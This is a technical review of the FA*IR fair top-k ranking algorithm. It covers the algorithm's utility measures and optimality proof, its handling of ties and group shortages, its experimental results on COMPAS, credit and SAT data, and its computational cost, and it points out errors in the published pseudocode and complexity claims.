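| 10–15 | 1 | 12 to 7 | Non-protected candidates have higher scores |
| 16 | 2 | 5 (protected) | The table requires a second protected candidate |
| 17–20 | 2 | 4 to 1 (protected) | Only protected candidates remain |

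The candidate with a score of 6 rises from fifteenth place to ninth, and the six candidates with scores from 12 to 7 each drop one place. The other thirteen stay where they were. The second requirement changes nothing, because the candidate with a score of 5 was already sixteenth.

When FA*IR promotes more than one document, the drops add up. In the toy search from the fairsearch manual, two "f" documents move up. The third "m" document drops one place, but the fourth and fifth each drop two.

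### How much each candidate loses

The two utility measures capture the cost of these moves. If candidate i has the score q(i), and the lowest score above them is q_min, then

utility(i) = q_min − q(i) if q_min < q(i), and 0 otherwise.

Candidates who are not in the list count as ranked below everyone in it. Ordering utility is the lowest value inside the list, and selection utility is the lowest value outside it. FA*IR needs only the scores and the order, whereas earlier methods required knowing the value of having a given candidate at a given position.

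In the list of twenty, the candidate with a score of 12 is now directly below the one with a score of 6 and so has a utility of 6 − 12 = −6. The next five candidates have utilities of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. The ordering utility is therefore −6. The selection utility is zero because nobody is left out.

The two measures differ for a top ten from the same pool. With the same p and α, the table again requires one protected candidate by the ninth place. The merge returns the scores 20 to 13, then 6, then 12, and leaves out the candidate with a score of 11, who was tenth in the colour-blind ranking. The selection utility is 6 − 11 = −5, and the ordering utility is 6 − 12 = −6.

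This example also shows why selection utility has priority. A top ten with the scores 20 to 13, then 6 and 5, would be in perfect score order and have an ordering utility of zero. But it would leave out the candidate with a score of 12, so its selection utility would be −7. If ordering utility had priority, an algorithm could improve it by removing candidates who were ranked below others with lower scores.

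An omitted candidate has a negative utility when a lower-scoring person is ranked ahead of them, even if the reordering did not take away their place. In the merged top ten, the omitted candidates with scores from 10 to 7 also have negative utilities because the list includes someone with a score of 6, but they would not have been in the colour-blind top ten either.

### Why no other list does better

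Zehlike and colleagues prove that the merge gives the best selection utility and then the best ordering utility among all lists that meet the table and keep each group in score order. They call the second condition in-group monotonicity, and it also applies to people left out of the list. The argument has four steps:

1. **Losses occur only between groups.** Since each group is in score order, nobody can lose to a member of their own group.
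2. **The number of protected candidates determines who is selected.** If a top ten has one protected candidate, it must contain the best protected candidate and the nine best non-protected ones. Two lists with the same number of protected candidates therefore contain the same people and have the same selection utility.
3. **The merge selects the right number.** If the colour-blind top k already has at least m(k) protected candidates, the merge selects the same people and nobody left out has a loss. If it has fewer, every acceptable list needs at least m(k). Going beyond m(k) would replace another non-protected candidate with a lower-scoring protected one, so the merge stops there.
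4. **The merge promotes a lower-scoring candidate only when it has to.** If it does so at place i, the list would fail at that place without the promotion. Every acceptable list must therefore have that candidate at place i or higher. The higher-scoring people directly affected would be below that candidate in any of those lists too.

The fourth step implies that no acceptable list gives any individual a smaller loss than the merge does, which is stronger than the original result. This matters because the two utility measures depend only on the largest loss. Suppose the candidate with a score of 5 were moved up to eleventh place in the reordered list of twenty. Five people would drop another place, and each would lose one more point. But the largest loss would still be six points, so the ordering utility would be the same. Both lists are optimal under the formal problem statement, but the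 merge never produces the changed one, in which five people drop for no reason.

The proof assumes that there is only one protected group and that the pool has enough candidates from each group. Zehlike and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that with several protected groups, a member of one can also be ranked below a lower-scoring member of another, and the proof no longer holds.

The merged list is also the best only for the table used, and a stricter table can force larger losses. The result doesn't show whether the table was a sensible choice. Finally, the proof treats the scores as accurate, even though FA\*IR is meant for cases in which they may be biased.

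### When a group runs out

The pseudocode in the 2017 paper doesn't cover empty queues. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.postprocessing.fair_topk.transformer*, from a Python library that includes a version of FA\*IR, shows one way to handle them. At each place, the program checks for empty queues before it uses the table. If no protected candidates remain, it takes the next non-protected one, and vice versa. If both queues are empty, it returns a list of fewer than k candidates.

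A shortage of protected candidates affects the tail of the list. Suppose the list of twenty had only one protected candidate, with a score of 1. The merge would move that person from twentieth place to ninth, and the list would pass at every place through the fifteenth. From the sixteenth place on, the table requires two protected candidates, so the list would fail in any order.

To meet the table, the pool needs only m(k) protected candidates, not the k that Zehlike and colleagues assume. For the list of twenty, two are enough. An operator can compare the number of protected candidates in the pool with the last entry in the table before reordering. This check is useful because the Holistic AI program does not retest the list after the merge and gives no warning if the list still fails.

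If the non-protected candidates run out instead, the list still passes, because the test has no upper limit on protected candidates. But all the remaining places go to one group, as the last five do in the list of twenty. *hyperFA\*IR* argues that this is unfair too, since people low in a ranking may still benefit from a waiting list or a fallback option. It gives the example of a real cohort of university students ranked by grades, where all the women were in about the top 70% of the list and everyone below that was a man.

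### Tied scores

When the candidates at the front of the two queues have the same score, the 2017 algorithm and Holistic AI's program both take the protected one. For ties within a group, Holistic AI's program keeps the candidates in their input order, while the 2022 paper allows any order in the colour-blind ranking.

Ties can be very common if the scores are coarse. One of the 2017 experiments uses results from the SAT, a US college admissions test, which are available in steps of 10 points up to 2,400, so 1.6 million applicants share at most 241 different scores.

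Breaking every tie in favour of the protected group can change a list a great deal when there are many ties. Suppose ten people have the same score and the original order alternates between men and women. With women as the protected group and p = 0.5, this order passes the test, but the 2017 merge would still put all five women first. Holistic AI's program would leave the list unchanged because it only reorders lists that fail.

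In an experiment in the 2022 paper, Zehlike and colleagues avoid the problem by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each score. The scores come from COMPAS, a tool used in parts of the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The noise puts tied candidates in random order and barely affects anyone else.

The choice of rule matters most at the cutoff, where it decides who is in the list. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) found a related problem in tests of systems that recommend items to groups of people. The tests check how highly a system ranks an item known to be right. In the programs the paper examined, the sorting rule tended to put that item first among tied items, which made the systems look better than they were.

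FA\*IR's utility measures do not include losses from ties. Zehlike and colleagues write that two people with equal qualifications should be treated equally, and that any departure from this is a loss of utility. But under their formula, a person has a loss only when someone with a strictly lower score is ranked higher. If two people tie and only one makes the list, the tie adds nothing to the other's measured loss.

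Another option is to leave some candidates tied. Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026), in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, point out that breaking ties arbitrarily can favour one group. Their method starts with a ranking that may contain ties and looks for the closest fair ranking, which may keep those ties, break them or add new ones. It measures distance by counting the pairs of candidates that reverse order, become tied or stop being tied.

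Their definition of fairness differs from FA\*IR's. They compare every member of one group with every member of the other and require each group to rank higher in about half of the pairs. Because this measure covers the whole ranking, it can miss a skewed top. For example, a list of five men, then ten women, then five men is perfectly balanced by this measure, although men hold the first five places.

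The method is also much harder to compute than FA\*IR's single pass through the list. The exact version could not handle more than 104 items in a reasonable time. Under the strictest fairness setting, Nigam and colleagues' faster approximate version matched the exact answer in about 85% of tests with fewer than 20 items, but in only 4% of tests with 50 or more. Even the exact version sometimes returned different, equally good rankings on different computers. A more basic difficulty for shortlists is that someone still has to decide who gets in when a tie crosses the cutoff.

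### Who bears the cost

In the list of twenty, the candidate with a score of 12 did nothing to cause the imbalance, but now ranks below someone with half that score. *hyperFA\*IR* describes this as a conflict between two ideas of fairness. Individual fairness requires treating people with similar scores similarly, while group fairness may require treating them differently.

Zehlike and colleagues respond that their measures make this loss explicit. A worst-case measure can improve only if specific people get a better outcome, so they argue that anyone can trace the trade-off between group fairness and utility to individuals.

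This feature is useful, but it only partly answers the objection. An employer can see who lost out and by how much, and can choose a lower p if the losses seem too large. But knowing the size of a loss does not justify it, and FA\*IR does not compensate the person who bears it. The justification has to come from the law or policy behind p.

The measures also depend on the same scores that may be biased. Suppose that bias has taken six points from every protected candidate in the list of twenty, so that their true scores run from 12 down to 7. The promoted candidate then has a true score of 12, the same as the person directly below, and no non-protected candidate has lost anything. The second-best protected candidate has a true score of 11 but is in sixteenth place, below someone with 7. By the true scores, four protected candidates are still ranked too low, but FA\*IR's measures would show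 losses for six non-protected candidates and none for protected ones.

Zehlike and colleagues say that the fairness condition limits the effect of biased scores. In this example, it does so for only one person. The merge benefits the highest-scoring members of the protected group because each group stays in score order. *hyperFA\*IR* notes a similar criticism of affirmative action in general, that it can help relatively privileged members of a disadvantaged group while neglecting the rest.

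## Effects on representation and ranking quality

In 2017, Zehlike and colleagues ran FA\*IR on four data sources and compared each result with the colour-blind ranking and with a ranking produced by a score repair that Feldman and colleagues had proposed in 2015.

| Data | Pool | k | Ranked by | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,000 | 1,000 | Low predicted risk of reoffending | African Americans, men or women |
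| German credit | 1,000 | 100 | Credit rating | Women, under-25s or under-35s |
| SAT | 1.6 million | 1,500 | Test score | Women |
| XING, three searches | 40 each | 40 | Experience and profile views | Women or men |

The COMPAS lists put the people least likely to reoffend first, as if to choose candidates for a pardon or a shorter sentence. The XING lists use a score created for the study, which adds each person's months of work and education and multiplies the sum by their profile views. They therefore don't follow XING's own ordering of the same people.

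The repair gives each protected candidate the score of the non-protected candidate at the same percentile within their group. For example, a woman who outscores 90% of women gets the score of a man who outscores 90% of men. Sorting by the new scores brings each group's share of the list close to its share of the pool. FA\*IR instead requires a value for p, which the team set to a multiple of 0.1 near the group's share of the data.

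### How NDCG works

The team measured ranking quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, a standard score for search results that gives most weight to the top of a list. Place i has the weight

1 / log₂(i + 1)

which is 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second, 0.29 for the tenth and 0.10 for the thousandth. To calculate NDCG, multiply each candidate's score by the weight of their place, add up the results, and divide by the total for the ideal list. The ideal list here is the colour-blind ranking, which therefore always gets 1.

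Reordering the middle of a list barely changes its NDCG. In the list of twenty from the previous section, FA\*IR put someone with a score of 12 below someone with a score of 6, yet the NDCG is 0.998. Reversing the whole list would still give 0.65, and a random order gives 0.83 on average.

Real data behave similarly. In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) put four datasets in random order and got NDCG values of 0.79 to 0.98 for the whole lists, but only 0.18 to 0.78 for the top ten. An NDCG of 0.98 over a whole list is therefore weaker evidence of a good ranking than it looks. Choosing 1,000 people at random from 18,000 would score lower than randomly reordering the 1,000 already selected, though, because it would also bring in low scorers.

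### What changed in the lists

The rank drop in this table is the number of places lost by the person with the largest ordering loss.

| Protected group and p | Share: colour-blind | Share: FA\*IR | Share: repair | NDCG: FA\*IR | NDCG: repair | Rank drop: FA\*IR | Rank drop: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans, 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 51% | 0.9858 | 0.9779 | 319 | 393 |
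| COMPAS, men, 0.8 | 73% | 77% | 81% | 1.0000 | 0.9973 | 161 | 294 |
| COMPAS, women, 0.2 | 28% | 28% | 19% | 0.9999 | 0.9972 | 1 | 278 |
| Credit, women, 0.7 | 74% | 74% | 69% | 1.0000 | 0.9988 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit, under 25, 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 15% | 0.9983 | 0.9952 | 7 | 8 |
| Credit, under 35, 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 55% | 0.9913 | 0.9853 | 30 | 36 |
| SAT, women, 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 56% | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 365 | 241 |

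FA\*IR had its largest effect on quality in the first COMPAS run, where it nearly doubled the share of African Americans and lowered NDCG by 1.4%. This average loss was small, but one person fell 319 places in a list of 1,000, to below someone whose score was lower by a fifth of the scale.

In the SAT run, one candidate fell 365 places, but the gap in scores was small. The reported ordering loss of 0.0167 corresponds to 40 points out of 2,400. Because many scores are tied, a difference of a few points can span hundreds of places.

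FA\*IR left the three XING lists unchanged because ranking by the team's own score already met its fairness requirement with p set to 0.3 or 0.4, close to each group's share of the forty people. But the repair method reordered all three lists and lowered their NDCG to between 0.94 and 0.99.

Raising p for credit applicants under 25 increased their share of the top 100 from 15%, about their share of the data, to 30%, with almost no change in NDCG and no large ordering loss.

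### Why p = 0.5 gave 46%

The 46% follows from the table of minimum counts. If a fair coin flip decided whether each of 1,000 places went to a protected candidate, the average count would be 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8. At the corrected significance of 0.0096, the test allows a count about 2.3 standard deviations, or 37 candidates, below the average, so the minimum is 463. The colour-blind list had only about 250, so the reordered list ended up at that minimum. Making the list half African American would have required a p of about 0.54.

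The same calculation reproduces the 50% for credit applicants under 35 and the 57% for women in the SAT run. The under-25 run is harder to explain because the 2017 paper gives no corrected significance level for k = 100 and p = 0.2. A level near 0.02, like those it lists for higher values of p, would require only 12 young applicants. The reported 15 matches the table's requirement at the uncorrected level of 0.1, so the team may have run this case without the correction.

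### Is FA\*IR better than the repair?

Zehlike and colleagues conclude that FA\*IR generally loses no more utility than the repair method. They also state in a note to their results that both methods reach the same share of protected candidates, but in most runs the shares differed.

This matters because both methods keep each group in score order, so the number of protected candidates determines the selection loss. The results fit this closely:

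- FA\*IR added fewer protected candidates than the repair in the runs for African Americans, men and under-35s, and had a smaller selection loss in all three. For African Americans, the losses were 0.109 and 0.130.
- Both methods reached 15% in the under-25 run, and both had a selection loss of 0.0462.
- FA\*IR added more women than the repair in the SAT run, and its selection loss was twice as large, at 0.0083 against 0.0042.

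The differences in selection loss therefore seem to reflect how much each method was required to do, and they don't show that either method chooses people better.

The under-25 run allows a fairer comparison of the order, since both lists contain the same people. FA\*IR had an ordering loss of 0.044, against 0.166 for the repair, and a slightly higher NDCG. But each group is in score order in both lists, so FA\*IR could only get a higher NDCG by placing the young applicants lower on the whole. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the credit ratings.

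In the other runs, FA\*IR did better mainly because it changed the list little or not at all. Women were already over-represented in the COMPAS and credit lists relative to their share of the data, and the repair reduced utility by removing the surplus. FA\*IR would suit an operator who only wants to protect women, but one who wants parity in both directions would prefer the repair here.

### When the scores are biased

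The colour-blind ranking gets a perfect NDCG score. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (2023) describes this as the usual practice in fair ranking, where "utility" means closeness to the uncorrected list. If the scores are biased, correcting them therefore lowers NDCG.

The list of twenty shows how misleading this can be. Suppose again that bias has taken six points from every protected candidate. NDCG then depends on which scores go into it:

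| List | NDCG with recorded scores | NDCG with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| FA\*IR | 0.998 | 0.999 |

With the recorded scores, FA\*IR appears to make the list worse. With the true scores, it makes the list better.

NDCG also doesn't measure how ranking errors are distributed among candidates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which covers software for sorting job applications, notes that a ranker can have a high overall NDCG and still systematically demote one group.

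Simulations avoid the problem of biased scores because the researcher knows the true scores. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) simulated 400 people in two equal-sized groups with the same distribution of skill. Simulated judges compared people in pairs and tended to underrate one group. Several algorithms turned the comparisons into rankings, and FA\*IR reordered these with p = 0.6 and α = 0.1.

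The reordering brought the rankings much closer to the true order of skill. It also reduced the gap in exposure, a group's average share of attention when higher places count for more. A rival method that directly targeted exposure also closed that gap, but did not make the rankings more accurate. This is some of the best evidence that FA\*IR can improve quality when the scores are biased.

However, Ahnert and colleagues found that FA\*IR widened the gap in ranking accuracy between the groups. A ranking can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors fall more heavily on one group.

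The simulation also favours FA\*IR because it assumes the groups are equally skilled. The team's real data, in which people judged who looked older in pairs of photographs, did not meet this assumption because the women were younger on average. On this data, another method that assumes equal groups ranked people less accurately than methods that ignored gender. FA\*IR might have had the same problem, but it could not be tested because its software could not handle a list that long.

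### Later comparisons

*hyperFA\*IR* distinguishes prefix tests such as FA\*IR's from measures of exposure and measures that compare candidates in pairs. Later studies have often evaluated FA\*IR with one of these other measures, and so against goals it was not designed for.

In *Modeling Ranking Properties with In-Context Learning*, Sinhababu, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) used FA\*IR as a baseline for document search. Their own method shows a language model an example of a balanced ranking and asks it to rank new documents. The two test collections were TREC Fair-2022, which labels documents as male or female, and Touché, which contains arguments for and against a position.

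*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) measures fairness with attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which compares each group's share of exposure with a target share. A perfect match scores 1. The target combines the group's share of the relevant documents with its share of the world population. The study calculates NDCG from separate relevance judgments, so NDCG can show whether FA\*IR promoted documents that did not answer the query.

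The table compares the top ten results of two search systems, BM25 and ColBERT, with those of FA\*IR:

| Collection and search system | NDCG before | NDCG with FA\*IR | AWRF before | AWRF with FA\*IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Fair-2022, BM25 | 0.497 | 0.374 | 0.490 | 0.722 |
| TREC Fair-2022, ColBERT | 0.485 | 0.211 | 0.207 | 0.590 |
| Touché, BM25 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.481 | 0.462 |
| Touché, ColBERT | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.360 |

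On TREC Fair-2022, FA\*IR greatly improved fairness but reduced NDCG by between a quarter and more than half, a far larger loss than in any of the 2017 runs. On Touché, the effects were small, and with BM25 both fairness and NDCG got slightly worse. Sinhababu and colleagues conclude that the loss of relevance limits FA\*IR's practical use. But the benchmark's combined score, which multiplies the two measures for each query, was higher for FA\*IR than for any other method on TREC Fair-2022.

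These results should be treated with caution because the reported settings cannot explain them. The paper gives the best settings as 0.1 and 0.2, swaps the meanings of p and α, and reports searching for p only between 0.4 and 0.85. Whichever of the two best settings is p, FA\*IR would not require any protected documents in the top ten, so the measured results would not change. The experiment must have used other settings or an extra step, so it is hard to say how strong a correction caused the losses.

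Ferrara and colleagues compared FA\*IR with Fair Bubble Sort, their method for continuous attributes such as age. Fair Bubble Sort swaps neighbours in the list until the correlation between age and rank is zero or small enough. FA\*IR needs two groups, so the researchers split people at the median and protected the half that appeared less often near the top.

On COMPAS, German credit and two other datasets, FA\*IR reached similar fairness to Fair Bubble Sort but changed the original order much more, as measured by the number of reversed pairs, each weighted by its difference in score. On artificial data, it improved fairness only modestly.

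The team, which includes FA\*IR co-author Francesco Bonchi, attributes the modest gains to FA\*IR guaranteeing only a minimum for one group, whereas their measure requires balance in both directions. Splitting ages at the median also treats a person just above it the same as the oldest person in the data. The team set k to only 400, although their measure covers the whole list and the largest dataset had 18,692 people. The study is a good reason not to use FA\*IR for age when exact ages matter, but it is weaker evidence of how FA\*IR handles groups that really are separate.

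### One list at a time

All of these experiments judge finished lists. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, argue that fair-ranking research relies too much on such tests, and Zehlike is one of the authors. They identify several things that a single list leaves out:

- A higher place may not lead to a better outcome. If recruiters discriminate, a promoted applicant may get more views but no job.
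- Early exposure can build on itself, because clicks and sales raise an item's later scores.
- People may game the rules. A seller might list the same product several times to collect more of the exposure that a fair ranking hands out.
- The data may be wrong. Platforms often have to guess people's gender or race, and those errors can harm the group that the ranking is supposed to help.

FA\*IR treats every search separately. If the scores stay the same, it promotes the same people to the same places each time a search is repeated, so any shortfall below the target proportion p never evens out. Methods that track exposure over time can make up for a shortfall in later lists.

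Patro and colleagues recommend simulating how rankings, users and candidates affect one another over time, with models based on real behaviour. They acknowledge that outside researchers often lack the data for this. The 2017 paper had already left for future work the related questions of how robust FA\*IR is to errors in the scores and what effect it has in a real application.

*Beyond Exposure* (2026) tests methods over 10,000 successive rankings and measures the income that items earn from their positions, but FA\*IR is not among the methods it lists. Other studies still use single lists. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work and leave repeated exposure and feedback for future research.

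The criticism matters most for platforms that run similar searches every day. For a single shortlist, testing the list itself gives the operator much more of the information they need, although it still can't show who gets the job. LinkedIn's trial came closer to measuring outcomes, but it tested a quota instead of FA\*IR.

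## Computing cost as the ranking grows

A platform has to reorder its results at every search, but this merge takes little compute. The platform needs a new minimum-count table only when k, p or α changes. Computing the corrected table can be slow for long rankings, because finding α_c requires building a table and calculating its failure probability many times.

Big O notation describes how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the list, k. A procedure that takes O(k²) steps needs at most some constant times k² steps once k is large, so doubling k roughly quadruples the work. The notation leaves out the constant, so it doesn't give a running time in seconds.

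### The merge

A program fills the two queues by reading all n candidates, keeping the best k of each group and then taking them out in order. Zehlike and colleagues gave the running time as O(n + k log k) in 2017, assuming that k is smaller than about n / log n. This keeps k log k no larger than about n, so most of the work is reading the pool. In their SAT experiment, n was 1.6 million and k was 1,500, which makes k log k about 16,000, or 1% of n. An ordinary top-k ranking also reads the whole pool, so the reordering adds very little computation.

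If each group is already sorted, the program can skip the first step. This is the case for search engine results, which are returned sorted and stay in order when split by group. The 2017 paper gives O(k log k) for this case, but merging two sorted lists takes only one comparison per position, so O(k) is enough.

Running time still depends on the implementation. The pseudocode in *hyperFA\*IR* reorders a single list in place, so each promotion shifts everyone between the candidate's old and new positions down by one. If many candidates come from far down the list, this can take on the order of n² moves. An implementation that uses two queues avoids this shifting.

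### Building a table and searching for α_c

For each position i, the program finds the smallest count whose cumulative binomial probability exceeds the significance level. A table requires k of these inverse-binomial calculations. In their 2020 note, Zehlike and colleagues report that each one takes O(i²) steps in their implementation, counting a single binomial probability as one step. A program would take this many steps if it tried the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and recomputed the whole sum for each.

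The sum 1² + 2² + ... + k² is about k³/3, so computing one table takes about 21 million steps for k = 400 and 1.1 billion for k = 1,500.

Each step of the search for α_c requires a new table and a new failure probability. The 2020 note counts at most k(k − 1)/2 legal tables. The largest possible sum of entries is actually k(k + 1)/2, but the difference hardly changes the number of steps. Halving a list of that size until one table is left takes about 8 steps for k = 20, 17 for k = 400 and 21 for k = 1,500. The number of steps grows as log k, so the note gives the search a running time of O(log k) times that of one step.

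However, the search halves the range of α_c rather than the list of tables, so the number of steps depends on how narrow a range of levels produces the right table. For the list of twenty, five trials are enough. The fifth, 0.078125, gives a table whose sum differs by one from the sums of the tables on either side. *Fair search core for Java*, fair-search's documentation for another package that implements FA\*IR, lists the same corrected level. The 2017 version of the search has no such stopping point, so its number of steps depends on the precision the programmer asks for. For example, narrowing a range of 0.1 to less than 0.0001 takes ten halvings.

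The remaining work is calculating the failure probability, which the 2017 and 2020 papers do in very different ways. The 2017 method goes through the ranking in blocks, each running up to the next increase in the minimum. It carries forward one probability for each possible number of protected candidates so far, at most k + 1 in all, and combines each with every possible count in the next block. Since the block lengths add up to at most k, the total work is O(k²). The example with k = 12 and p = 0.5 takes 67 multiplications.

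The table below gives rough numbers of steps, ignoring constants.

| Step | How often | Growth | k = 400 | k = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, after reading the pool | Every search | k log k | 3,500 | 16,000 |
| Minimum-count table, 2020 implementation | Every α_c tried | k³/3 | 21 million | 1.1 billion |
| Failure probability, 2017 method | Every α_c tried | k² | 160,000 | 2.3 million |

For k = 1,500 and 21 trials, the 2017 method needs about 47 million steps, which should take a program in a fast language less than a second.

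### The 2020 recursion

The 2020 note replaces this method with a recursion, a procedure that calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. Let R(j, c) be the chance that a fair list passes from block j onwards if it already has c protected candidates. Block j has b(j) places, and the list needs at least j protected candidates by the end of it. Then

R(j, c) = Σ f(x; b(j), p) · R(j + 1, c + x)

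where f(x; b, p) is the binomial probability of x protected candidates in b places. The sum runs over x from the smallest number that passes, which is j − c or zero if c is already large enough, up to b(j). After the last block, R is 1. The program does the following at each block:

1. Work out how many more protected candidates the block needs.
2. Try every number from that minimum up to the length of the block.
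3. For each number, call the same procedure on the remaining blocks with the new total.
4. Multiply the answer by the binomial probability of that number, and add up the results.

For p = 0.5, α_c = 0.1 and k = 12, the blocks have 4, 3, 2 and 3 places. The recursion gives these chances of passing the rest of the test:

| Protected candidates so far | After place 4 | After place 7 | After place 9 |
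|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | Already failed | Already failed |
| 2 | 94.9% | 68.8% | Already failed |
| 3 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a list has two protected candidates in its first seven places and must have a third by the ninth. It has a 50% chance of getting exactly one in the next two places, and then an 87.5% chance of passing the last block. It has a 25% chance of getting two, in which case it is certain to pass. Its total chance of passing is 50% × 87.5% + 25%, or 68.8%.

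Weighting the first column by the chances of one, two, three or four protected candidates in the first four places gives 85.4%, the same result as the 2017 method.

The printed pseudocode contains an error that changes the result. The loop that tries each number of candidates for a block adds that number to the running total, then keeps the enlarged total for the next try. After it tries one and then two candidates in the first block, the total is three instead of two. The procedure therefore accepts some lists that should fail, and the failure probability for k = 12 comes out at 12.5% instead of 14.6%. Passing on the sum without changing the original total fixes the error. The Java package seems to be free of it, since fair-search lists correct failure probabilities of 14.7% and 10.5% for the two tables in the list of twenty.

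### Counting the combinations

With that mistake fixed, the recursion is correct but repeats a lot of work. For example, a list can reach three protected candidates by the ninth place in five ways that differ in how many fall into each block. The recursion follows all five and calculates the same 87.5% each time.

Zehlike and colleagues state that there are at most

b(1) · b(2) · ... · b(m(k))

ways to distribute the protected candidates among the blocks. They multiply this product by the cost of one binomial probability to get the running time. For k = 12 the product is 4 · 3 · 2 · 3 = 72.

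The stated upper bound is actually a minimum for any procedure that visits every passing combination separately. The product of the block lengths counts only the combinations with at least one protected candidate in every block. Those all pass, but so do others, such as those with two in the first block and none in the second, if enough follow later. In the example, 167 combinations pass. A block of three places can hold zero, one, two or three protected candidates, which makes four possibilities, so a true upper bound adds one to each block length before multiplying. This gives 5 · 4 · 3 · 4 = 240.

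Both products grow very quickly as the list gets longer. The next table uses p = 0.5 and a significance level of 0.1 at each position. The last column counts the pairs of block and running total that a passing list can reach.

| k | Blocks | Product of block lengths | Product with one added to each length | Pairs of block and running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 72 | 240 | 26 |
| 40 | 16 | 1 million | 300 million | 236 |
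| 100 | 44 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²² | About 1,400 |
| 400 | 187 | About 10⁶⁰ | About 10⁹² | About 21,000 |

At a billion combinations per second, the computation for a single value of α_c would take under a second for k = 40, at least 23 days for k = 100, and more than 10⁴³ years for k = 400. The corrected level for k = 400 is stricter than 0.1, but this hardly changes the exponent. A smaller p gives fewer, longer blocks, but the product is still above 10³⁰ for k = 400 and p = 0.1.

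The last column grows far more slowly. Even a program that stored every running total from 0 to 400 after each of the 187 blocks would hold only about 75,000 values.

### Which results to store

Programs usually avoid repeated work by storing results, and the 2020 note includes a form of this. The program keeps a hash map, a table for looking up values by key. Each key is a full prefix, the sequence of counts in the blocks so far, and its value is the probability of that sequence.

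Storing prefixes doesn't remove the explosion. A list with one protected candidate in each of the first two blocks has the key (1, 1), while a list with two in the first block and none in the second has the key (2, 0). The program treats these keys separately, although both lists have two protected candidates after seven places and the same 68.8% chance of passing the rest of the test. The recursion also reaches each full prefix only once, so storing it saves no work later in the same calculation.

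If the key is instead the block and the running total, both lists share the entry for "block 3, two so far". The program calculates R(3, 2) once and looks it up the second time. For k = 12, there are 229 passing prefixes of all lengths but only 26 pairs of block and total. For k = 400, this key reduces more than 10⁶⁰ combinations to about 21,000 pairs, each needing a sum of at most five terms.

The 2017 method uses the same shortcut but works forwards from the first block, while the recursion works backwards from the last. Zehlike and colleagues use a related idea in their 2022 method for several groups, storing duplicate nodes of the tree only once per level.

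A program can save still more computation by stopping as soon as the running total reaches m(k), the minimum for the whole list. The list can't fail after that, so R is 1, but the printed recursion still goes through all the remaining blocks. For k = 12, stopping early leaves only the six values below 100% in the table above to calculate before the final sum.

The note's figure for memory is also doubtful. Zehlike and colleagues give O(k) space for the recursion, made up of the block lengths and one stored probability per position. But a map with an entry for every prefix grows exponentially. O(k) would be right if the program kept only the current prefix, but then it would have no stored prefixes to look up. If the map were keyed by block and running total instead, it would need at most O(k²) memory, and a program that works through one block at a time would need only O(k).

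### How the published figures fit together

The published costs seem to contradict each other. The 2017 paper lists corrected levels for rankings of up to 1,500 places, but the formula in the 2020 note implies that the computation would be infeasible even for k = 100.

This is because the two papers describe different procedures for calculating the same number, and only the 2017 calculation merges lists with equal running totals. Zehlike and colleagues call the 2020 recursion dynamic programming, but that term normally means solving each smaller problem once and reusing the answer, which describes the 2017 method better.

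The 2020 note presents its formula as a worst case and reports no measured running times. The public software is documented for k up to 400, which would be impossible if the programs followed the printed recursion literally, so a programmer should check the code before attributing a slow run to the formula.

*hyperFA\*IR* gives the complexity of finding α_c as O(k² log k) and cites both papers. This matches the 2017 method, with k² for each failure probability and log k for a binary search. It doesn't match the 2020 recursion, and it leaves out the k³ complexity of the 2020 table. Elsewhere the paper describes the search as linear, but testing levels one after another would not produce the logarithm.

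The paper also argues that simulation is often faster because it needs no search. By its formulas, simulating about a million lists takes about a million times k steps, while the exact method takes k² log k, so the exact method takes fewer steps until k reaches about 60,000. Constant factors could change that threshold a lot, but the formulas give little reason to prefer simulation for one protected group and a list of a few hundred places.

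An implementer can combine the 2020 search for the closest table with the 2017 calculation of the failure probability, because the search works with any correct way of calculating that probability.

### Updating the table instead of recalculating it

Once computing the failure probability takes only k² steps, computing the table is slower. At k = 1,500, the 2020 implementation would need about 500 times as many steps for the table as for the probability. Almost all of that work is avoidable because neighbouring positions have nearly the same binomial sum.

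Suppose a program knows F(t; i, p), the chance of at most t protected candidates in i places, and f(t; i, p), the chance of exactly t. Adding a place can push a list above t only if it had exactly t and the new candidate is protected. Therefore

F(t; i + 1, p) = F(t; i, p) − p · f(t; i, p)

The chance of exactly t changes by a simple factor:

f(t; i + 1, p) = f(t; i, p) · (1 − p)(i + 1) / (i + 1 − t)

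As in the calculation by hand, the program only has to test the current minimum at each new position. If that count fails, the program moves from t to t + 1 with

f(t + 1; i, p) = f(t; i, p) · p(i − t) / ((1 − p)(t + 1))

and adds the result to F.

For p = 0.5 and a level of 0.1, the minimum rises to one at the fourth place, where the chance of exactly one protected candidate is 25% and the chance of at most one is 31.3%. At the fifth place, the chance of at most one falls by 12.5 points (half of 25%) to 18.8%. The chance of exactly one is now 15.6%, so at the sixth place the chance of at most one falls by half of that, 7.8 points, to 10.9%. After one more update, it is 6.3% at the seventh place, which is below the level, so the minimum rises to two. A full calculation gives the same values.

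A table then takes at most two updates per position, or 3,000 for k = 1,500, instead of about a billion steps. The updates also avoid probabilities too small for the standard number format on most computers, such as the roughly 10⁻⁴⁵² chance of no protected candidates in 1,500 fair tosses. They follow the count near the significance level, where the probabilities are large enough to store.

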